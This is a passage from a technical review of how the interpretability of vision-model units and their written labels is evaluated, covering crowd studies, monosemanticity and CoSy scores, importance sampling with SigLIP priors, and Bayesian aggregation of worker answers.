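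They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and found that models with higher classification accuracy tended to have lower scores. But the score has the same weakness as the test it imitates. Photographs of ballplayers look alike whether a unit responds to the fence, the uniform or both, so all three kinds of unit could score highly. The researchers suggest training models to raise the score directly, but this might only produce units whose strongest photographs look alike, while their weaker responses remain as hard to predict as before.

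The Monosemanticity Score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* also relies on similarity but uses a large set of images instead of only the extremes. It averages the similarity of every pair of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit. To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers two sets of strongly activating images and asked which set was more focused on one thing.

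The workers' majority choice matched the score 79.0 per cent of the time overall. Agreement was only 55.7 per cent when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, but 93.5 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score is therefore useful for telling a clear unit from a muddled one, but not very useful for telling which of two similar units is clearer. The overall figure assumes that all differences from 0 to 0.9 are equally common, so it would be lower for a collection of units with similar scores.

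### Single neurons and learned directions

All nine models in the 2023 study might have looked equally hard to understand because the researchers tested single neurons and channels. In a study of 481 people, Colin and colleagues compared single neurons with combinations of neurons found by non-negative matrix factorisation.

They started with 80 neurons in each of two models, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that excited it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer, which gave a table A. They then looked for two smaller tables, Z and D, that minimise

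‖A − ZDᵀ‖,

with no negative numbers in either. Each column of D is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each image. Because the amounts can't be negative, the method has to build up activations by adding patterns together, without letting them cancel out.

The researchers learned ten directions for each neuron and kept the one that was most often strongest across the 300 images. If a neuron responded to both trams and yellow flowers, for example, the chosen direction might respond mostly to trams.

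A direction that people recognise easily is of little use if it doesn't affect the model's decisions. Colin and colleagues therefore estimated each neuron's and direction's effect on those decisions by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the class score was to small changes in that activation. Neurons and directions did not differ significantly in ResNet50, and directions were slightly more important in VGG16. The comparison between them was therefore fair in this respect, although this doesn't show that either kind of unit has much effect on the model's decisions.

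Each participant saw only neurons or only directions and completed 40 trials. After excluding people who failed the checks, the researchers analysed 392 participants across three experiments. In the first, the weak examples came from the 20 images that activated the unit least, as in earlier studies. In the other two, they tried to stop people from solving the task by recognising the kind of object. They searched the 400 weakest images for nine with the same ImageNet labels as the strong examples, and used broader categories when there were too few exact matches.

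| Model | Weak examples | Neurons | Directions | Gap | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Weakest images | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points | 0.27 |
| ResNet50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points | 0.42 |
| VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points | 0.22 |

Each effect size is the z value from the study's test divided by the square root of the number of participants. By the usual convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large, so the advantage of directions was real but moderate. In the second experiment, people made errors on 23.8 per cent of trials with neurons and 14.9 per cent with directions, a reduction of more than a third.

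Matching the categories changed accuracy surprisingly little. Either people had seldom relied on the kind of object, or the matching didn't stop them. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the matching had only partly worked. Broader categories are probably a weak point, because a monkey and a dog are both mammals but are easy to tell apart. Near-miss images would be a stricter control.

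People recognised directions more easily in deeper layers, but neurons showed no significant trend with depth. People also did better with ResNet50 than with VGG16 when they saw directions (85.1 against 81.5 per cent), but not when they saw neurons. ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues describe as consistent with more superposition. The finding that all models are about equally hard to understand may therefore apply only to individual neurons. Two models are too few to tell whether larger models have clearer directions.

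The method may also slightly favour directions. Each one came from images that already excited a neuron, and the researchers chose the direction that best covered those images, so its strongest images were likely to share a theme. The new photographs also came from the extremes of activation, so it is unclear whether directions are any easier to recognise at moderate activations.

### Clicking on the pattern

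Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem of choosing a second photograph by testing participants on only one at a time. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) introduced the method. Participants see a synthetic image of an SAE unit's pattern and nine strongly activating photographs with heatmaps, then click where they expect to find the pattern in a new photograph. The score depends on how the clicked point ranks on the new photograph's heatmap, and a point of average strength scores 50 per cent.

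The researchers compared DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, with a version of DINOv2 trained further on people's judgements of similarity. They analysed answers from 119 people. The median score was 71.2 per cent for DINOv2, 78.1 for DINOv3 and 86.8 for the version trained on human judgements. Only that version differed significantly from the others. Its units responded to smaller, more consistent areas, but its accuracy on ImageNet was 77 per cent, compared with 84 for the original DINOv2.

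In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, the same three researchers extended the test to six vision transformers and 228 people.

| Model | How it learned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0% |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80.0% |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4% |
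| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and foundation models are consistently less interpretable than models trained on labelled photographs. The ranking fits this, but ViT-S scored almost the same as DINOv3 and CLIP. The difference between the two groups comes mostly from ViT-B at the top and SigLIP and DINOv2 at the bottom, so predicting a new model's score from its type of training alone would be risky.

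How a model groups objects may matter more. The researchers measured how often each model agreed with people about which of three objects was the odd one out. Models that agreed more often also scored higher in the clicking test (a correlation of 0.84). Neither agreement about finer differences between images nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted the scores. With only six models, one unusual result could change the correlation considerably.

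Clicking is a better test than choosing between a fish and a dog, because participants have to find the pattern within a scene. But a score of 50 per cent represents a point of average strength, and people who had seen no examples might score higher by clicking on the most prominent object. In the occlusion study, people without examples beat chance. Testing a group who saw only the new photograph would show how much the examples help. A click also has the same limitation as an activation mask, since someone looking for the uniform may click on the fence in front of it.

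### Ratings with and without highlights

Heatmaps and other highlights could still help people notice a pattern. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a classifier built so that each unit's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from individual pixels. The highlights show these contributions, so they are more faithful to the model than an ordinary activation mask.

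The researchers randomly chose 200 SAE units, half from early layers and half from late ones, and 60 ordinary channels for comparison. They showed 38 volunteers the ten images that activated each unit most strongly, and the volunteers rated how interpretable the unit was on a five-point scale. For each SAE unit, some groups of volunteers saw the images with highlights and others saw them without. Every volunteer saw both kinds of display but for different units, so a generous or strict rater would affect both conditions.

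The volunteers rated the SAE units as much more interpretable than the channels. Highlights raised the average rating, particularly for early-layer units, which gained about half a point. Early units often respond to small or simple patterns that are easy to miss in a whole photograph, which probably explains their larger gain. Ratings rose by 2.5 points for a unit that responded to upward-facing curves and by 3 points for one that responded to backgrounds.

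However, the detailed comparison covers only units with an average rating of 2.5 or less when shown without highlights. Some of those units will have had low ratings by chance, especially as the 38 volunteers were divided into ten groups of about four. These units would tend to get higher ratings from another group even if the highlights made no difference, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of highlighting.

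Ratings also measure whether people think they see a pattern, not whether they can use it to predict anything. Volunteers could instead look at the examples with or without highlights, then choose between two new photographs. Their choices would show whether the highlights had improved their understanding or only their confidence.

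## Checking a written label against all of a unit's responses

A label should describe how a unit responds to every photograph, but ratings of top-activating images test it only on those that activate the unit most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, warn that a unit may do different things at different levels of activation. They discuss the limits of showing only the five strongest images, and sample others from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent of a unit's activations. In a collection of 50,000 photographs, those ranges hold 50, 500 and 2,500 images, so a label that fits the first five may not fit most of the rest. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* similarly argues that looking only at extreme activations misses information in the middle levels.

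### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the usual crowd rating as the share of highly activating images that contain the labelled pattern. If a label is meant to predict when the unit responds, this share is the label's recall. Its counterpart is precision:

recall = (active images with the pattern) / (all active images)

precision = (active images with the pattern) / (all images with the pattern).

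Zhou and colleagues called the first of these shares "precision" because they treated the unit as a detector of the pattern. Here, the label serves as a detector of the unit's response.

People who see only active images can't measure precision, because they never see an image that has the pattern but doesn't activate the unit. They can measure recall, but only for the strongest responses. Suppose a unit responds to fences, and 200 of 50,000 photographs contain one. In 50 of those 200, a ballplayer in uniform stands behind the fence, and these 50 activate the unit slightly more than the other 150. Another 100 photographs show baseball uniforms without a fence. Outdoor scenes appear in 20,000 photographs, including all 200 with fences.

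| Label | Fits the nine strongest images | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | yes | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ballplayer behind a fence | yes | 25% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Baseball uniform | yes | 25% | 33% | 0.29 |
| Outdoor scene | yes | 100% | 1% | 0.08 |

Someone who saw only the nine strongest images would accept all four labels. The last column gives the result of a stricter test, the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the pattern in all N photographs:

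ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ āᵢ c̄ᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the activation for photograph i, and cᵢ is 1 if the photograph contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. The bars mean that each list has been shifted and rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, the unit in the table is either on or off. For such a unit and a rare pattern, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of precision and recall, so a label needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

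The test can distinguish "fence" from "baseball uniform" only because the collection includes fences without uniforms and uniforms without fences. If the two always appeared together, both labels would score 1, and a researcher would need an edited pair of images to choose between them.

### Generating pictures of the label

To calculate the correlation, someone has to find out which photographs contain the pattern. The CoSy test, by Kopf and colleagues, avoids this work by using generated pictures. It has two ways of comparing the unit's responses to these pictures with its responses to ordinary control photographs.

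The first score, the AUC, is how often a generated picture excites the unit more than a control photograph does. The second is the mean activation difference:

MAD = (average for generated pictures − average for control photographs) / (standard deviation for control photographs).

If the control photographs have an average activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the generated pictures average 3, the MAD is 4.

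CoSy works only if the model responds to generated pictures much as it does to real ones. Kopf and colleagues checked this on output units, whose correct labels are the names of the classes. In four classifiers, these units responded slightly more to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. Correct labels had an average AUC of at least 0.98 in every classifier, while random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

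They then tested three automatic labellers on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six models. The average AUC was between 0.78 and 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, between 0.44 and 0.65 for MILAN, and between 0.73 and 0.96 for INVERT. This score favours INVERT because INVERT also uses AUC to choose its labels, picking the concept whose photographs the unit best separates from others.

MILAN's low scores are due partly to its labels and partly to the test. Some labels, such as "similar patterns", are too vague to predict a unit's responses. Others, such as "white areas", may be correct for some units but are hard for an image generator to draw. The same difficulty could help explain why all the labellers scored lower in early layers, where units tend to respond to colours and textures.

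CoSy comes closer to measuring precision than recall, because it tests whether pictures with the pattern excite the unit. It can therefore accept labels that are too narrow. "Ballplayer behind a fence" could get a nearly perfect score even though it misses three-quarters of the photographs that excite the unit. Ratings of top images have the opposite problem of accepting labels that are too broad. "Baseball uniform" could also score well on CoSy if the image generator happened to put the player behind a fence.

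### Finding a rare pattern in 50,000 photographs

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025, revised 2026) instead estimates the correlation from real photographs and people's answers. Mechanical Turk workers saw a label and 15 photographs, and selected the photographs that contained the pattern. They did not see which photographs excited the unit, so they had no reason to favour a label that suited its strongest images.

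Each task cost $0.06 including fees, or $0.004 per photograph. At three answers per photograph, checking one label against all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would cost $600. A random sample would be much cheaper but would often be useless. If 50 of the photographs contain the pattern, a random sample of 180 has an 84 per cent chance of including none of them.

The researchers used importance sampling, which draws informative photographs more often and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is an average of the terms āᵢc̄ᵢ, and most of them are small. The estimate varies least if each photograph's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its term. But the terms depend on which photographs contain the pattern, which is what the workers are supposed to find out. The researchers therefore used estimates from the vision-language model SigLIP to choose the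 photographs:

q(xᵢ) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(xᵢ) + 0.2/N,

where q(xᵢ) is the probability of drawing photograph i and q_SigLIP is the best set of probabilities if SigLIP's estimates are correct. To correct for the uneven selection, they multiplied each photograph's term by (1/N)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose this makes each of the 50 photographs with the pattern 160 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample. A sample of 180 would then include about 29 draws of such photographs on average, instead of 0.18, and each would count 1/160 as much. The 0.2/N term ensures that photographs SigLIP overlooked can still be drawn, and that no photograph counts more than five times as much as in a random sample.

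In simulations, this method needed about one-thirteenth as many photographs as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the benefit depended on how well SigLIP recognised the pattern. With 180 photographs per unit, the average error in the correlation fell from 68 to 9 per cent for the 1,059 units whose patterns SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For the 217 units on which SigLIP did little better than chance, the error hardly changed (27.1 against 26.8 per cent). Choosing photographs by the unit's activation alone also did much better than random sampling.

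### Thousands of false alarms

The other problem is that workers make mistakes. The 2025 version of the study put their error rate at 13 per cent, and the 2026 version puts it at about 23 per cent. Even a small error rate badly distorts the results when the pattern is rare, because a worker can wrongly report it in so many photographs. The table shows what would happen if one worker checked all 50,000 photographs for a pattern that appears in 50 of them. The last row assumes that the unit responds equally to those 50 and not at all to the others, so the true correlation is 1.

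| | 13% error rate | 23% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" answers | about 44 | about 39 |
| False "yes" answers | about 6,494 | about 11,489 |
| Measured correlation for a perfect label | 0.07 | 0.04 |

This calculation is too pessimistic in that it treats all mistakes as equally likely. A worker looking for ground beetles is more likely to mislabel another beetle than a bus. The researchers tried letting the error rate vary between photographs and labels, but this gave slightly worse results, perhaps because even nine answers per photograph were too few to estimate so many rates.

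A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. If three workers each have a 23 per cent error rate and make their mistakes independently, the majority is still wrong 13 per cent of the time, which would leave about 6,700 false alarms. The researchers instead used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the pattern is present. For y "yes" answers and n "no" answers,

P = π(1 − η)ʸηⁿ / [π(1 − η)ʸηⁿ + (1 − π)ηʸ(1 − η)ⁿ],

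where η is the error rate and π is the prior, the probability of the pattern before anyone has answered.

With two "yes" answers, a prior of 1 per cent and the original error rate of 13 per cent, the first product is 0.01 × 0.87² = 0.0076 and the second is 0.99 × 0.13² = 0.0167. The probability that the pattern is present is therefore 0.0076/0.0243, or about 0.31, so it is still more likely to be absent even though two people reported it. At the revised error rate of 23 per cent, the probability is 0.10, and a third "yes" would raise it to 0.27.

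The researchers either set the prior at 5 per cent for every photograph or take it from SigLIP. If two photographs each get two "yes" answers and one "no", a majority vote treats them alike. With SigLIP's priors and a 23 per cent error rate, the probability is 0.83 for a photograph with a prior of 60 per cent but 0.03 for one with a prior of 1 per cent.

This way of combining answers reduced the number needed per photograph by a factor of about three. The final study used 180 photographs per label and three workers per photograph, so each label cost $2.16 to check and 1,000 labels cost $2,160. The researchers estimate that random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy, or about 40 times as much. The 2025 version, which used 90 photographs and two workers, had reported a 150-fold reduction, from $108,000 to $720.

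The correlation for a single label still has an expected error of 20 to 25 per cent. According to the supplement, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per label used without SigLIP. The final study combined 540 human answers per label with SigLIP's estimates, and SigLIP alone had only about 15 per cent more error than this combination.

### Five automatic labellers

The researchers used the method to compare five automatic labellers on 100 randomly chosen units from each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. The labellers were CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, INVERT, Linear Explanations and MAIA, an agent that here uses GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images. The first three columns of results use SigLIP's estimates as the prior, and the last column gives every photograph the same prior.

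| Labeller | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Average | Average with the same prior throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

The 2025 version reported a best average of 0.19, also for Linear Explanations. That figure is an average of the results from both kinds of prior, and the equivalent in the final version is 0.16.

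*Beyond Top Activations* suggests that Linear Explanations succeeds because it is the only one of the five methods that fits a unit's whole range of activations. This is plausible, but the comparison may favour Linear Explanations. The version tested used SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP's estimates then served as the prior for deciding which photographs contained the pattern. When every photograph was given the same prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was much smaller and not statistically significant in either model studied. Taking the prior from a newer model, SigLIP 2, gave similar results to using SigLIP, but the two are closely related and may make the same mistakes.

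A separate test gives Linear Explanations some support. For each class in three other photo collections, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest to the class name, then measured how well its activation identified the class. Linear Explanations did best on all three, though its lead on the scene photos of Places365 was negligible (0.727 against 0.726 for CLIP-Dissect).

Describe-and-Dissect came last in the main comparison, even though people had preferred its labels to CLIP-Dissect's when they saw only the ten strongest images. The two studies aren't quite comparable, since this one replaced the language model in Describe-and-Dissect with a newer one. But a preference for detailed labels would explain both results, because a detailed label can describe the ten strongest images very well and still miss the many weaker responses to similar things.

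MAIA did no better, despite being far slower and more expensive. Labelling 100 ResNet-50 units cost about $65, and labelling the whole layer would take about 255 hours, compared with five minutes for CLIP-Dissect. MAIA sometimes produced the best label of any method, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but at other times its labels were too specific or missed the pattern. MILAN, which learned from people's descriptions of top-activating images, scored 0.09 on the ResNet-50 and 0.02 on the transformer in the automatic test used to choose methods for the human comparison, and was not chosen.

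### How bad is a correlation of 0.2?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one quantity accounts for in another. By this measure, the best method's labels accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in a typical unit's activation. The researchers conclude that labelling methods need to improve, that models need to become more interpretable, or both.

However, a low correlation doesn't always mean that the label is wrong. If generated pictures excite a unit about as much as real photographs of the same pattern do, CoSy's mean activation difference can be converted into a correlation:

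ρ = MAD · √(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the share of photographs that contain the pattern. Each class makes up one in a thousand of ImageNet's validation photographs, so the square root is 0.032. Kopf and colleagues found that the correct labels of output units had average MADs of 6.5 for a ResNet-18 and 13.1 for a vision transformer. Those figures correspond to correlations of only about 0.20 and 0.41. A unit that varies a little across all photographs can't correlate strongly with a rare pattern, even if it responds very strongly when the pattern appears.

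The same formula helps explain how CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 units could have an AUC of 0.95 in CoSy and a correlation of only 0.14 in the crowdsourced study. Their average MAD in CoSy was 4.98, which would give a correlation of about 0.16 for a pattern that appears in one photograph out of a thousand. The studies used different units and lists of possible labels, so the close match may be partly luck. But both results can be accurate. A picture of the labelled pattern nearly always excites the unit more than an ordinary photograph, even though the label accounts for little of the unit's overall responses.

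Correlation is therefore better for comparing several labels for one unit than for deciding whether a single label is good enough. Several units in the transformer did have labels with high correlations, above 0.5, including one unit that seemed to respond only to Alpine ibex and other mountain goats.

### Predicting activations from one's own label

In their 2026 survey, Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether people could use the labels they wrote to predict a unit's response. Checking whether a photograph contains "water" doesn't show whether the person who wrote that label could do this. Participants labelled two units and then made predictions. Both units came from an SAE trained on DINOv2's activations for photographs of birds. One responded to tree branches and the other to water.

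For each unit, participants saw five top-activating images divided into a grid of 16 squares, with the activation in each square marked as low, medium or high. They wrote down what the unit seemed to respond to, then predicted the activation in every square of ten new images, five strongly activating and five random. The survey took 25 minutes on average, so it covered only two units. The results cover 16 of the 21 participants.

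A language model, Gemma, did the same task using captions another model had written for each square. The researchers call the correlation between predicted and actual activations the autointerpretability score.

| Unit | People (average) | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Most people identified the right pattern, so naming the units was easier than predicting their activations. One participant noticed that the water unit responded more strongly to more pronounced waves. Details like this help separate medium activations from high ones, which the label "water" alone doesn't do. The averages excluded five people with missing or vague explanations. Including them would probably have lowered the averages, since they had less to base their predictions on.

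The researchers also compared people's scores with Gemma's on each image and found a correlation of 0.62. They left out six of the 20 images because the unit was inactive in every square. With only 14 images left, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The correlation suggests that people and Gemma tended to do badly on the same images. Because it compares scores across images and the study covered only two units, it can't show whether Gemma would rank a hundred units in the same order as people would.

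This test is stricter than rating a label on the strongest images, because it includes random photographs and also tests where in each image the unit responds. Every photograph shows a bird, so the label "bird" would do little to distinguish strong images from random ones. But half the test images still come from the top of the unit's range, and the test doesn't make it easier to separate patterns that share a square.

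### Measures that disagree about SAE units

Chiaburu and colleagues then calculated Gemma's score for 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, and compared it with standard measures that need no labels. All 27 SAEs reconstructed the model's activations well, accounting for 89 to 99 per cent of the variation. But Gemma's average scores were only 0.02 to 0.43, so an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without having units that are easy to label.

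The standard measures mostly didn't correlate strongly with one another, and none correlated strongly with Gemma's score. Some of the strong correlations had the wrong sign. For example, SAEs with fewer units active at a time tended to have more overlap between their two most similar directions, though in theory a good SAE has both few active units and little overlap.

Whether an SAE appears to help can depend on the measure. For the last layer of DINOv2 and the bird photographs, Gemma predicted SAE units better than the model's original units (0.35 against 0.28). But the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a unit's activating images are, was higher for the original units (0.060 against 0.050).

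Part of this disagreement may come from how the researchers calculated the Monosemanticity Score. They weighted each pair of images by the unit's activations, but divided the total by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. A unit that responds fully and equally to 1 per cent of images, and not at all to the rest, would score about 0.0001 even if those images were nearly identical. The score therefore penalises selective units, even though SAEs are supposed to make units selective. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give a fairer comparison.

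Gemma's score has weaknesses too, because a low value could mean that the unit has no clear pattern, that the captions left the pattern out, or that Gemma reasoned badly. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the captions clearly contain useful information, but the drop doesn't show how much information they leave out.

### What these tests leave out

Human checks of a label depend on the people doing them. The workers in *Beyond Top Activations* had each completed more than 10,000 approved tasks with an approval rate above 98 per cent, yet their agreement on test photographs had a kappa of only 0.40. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on photographs for the same units. Statistical corrections can allow for careless mistakes, but they can't make up for knowledge the workers lack. If most workers can't recognise an Alpine ibex, the label "Alpine ibex"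 will seem to fit badly even when it is correct, and "animal on a rock" may score higher.

Most of these tests also assign each unit a single pattern. One ResNet-50 unit responded to both trains and invertebrates, so neither "train" nor "invertebrate" could fully describe it. If a unit responds equally to two rare patterns that occur equally often and never together, a perfect label for one of them has a correlation of at most about 0.71 with the unit's responses. With four such patterns, the limit is 0.50.

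Linear Explanations can combine several patterns in one label, each with its own weight. In an automatic test that used SigLIP to judge which patterns were present, combining patterns raised its average correlation from 0.24 to 0.38 for the ResNet-50, with a mean of 4.7 patterns per label. For the transformer, the correlation rose only from 0.30 to 0.35, with 1.8 patterns per label. These results fit the researchers' impression that the ResNet-50 units were more polysemantic. But longer labels are harder to understand, and they cost more to check because workers have to look for each pattern separately.

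Finally, all these tests examine what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the model's output. Two units can have nearly identical top images but different effects, as Gu and colleagues' pair of SAE units showed. Testing for such differences requires changing the unit's activation. In work on language models, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces intervention scoring, which evaluates how interpretable the effects of such changes are. For a classifier's deep features, the last layer's weights provide some of the same information. A unit could match "fence" perfectly and still add nothing to the score for "ballplayer" if its weight for that class is zero.
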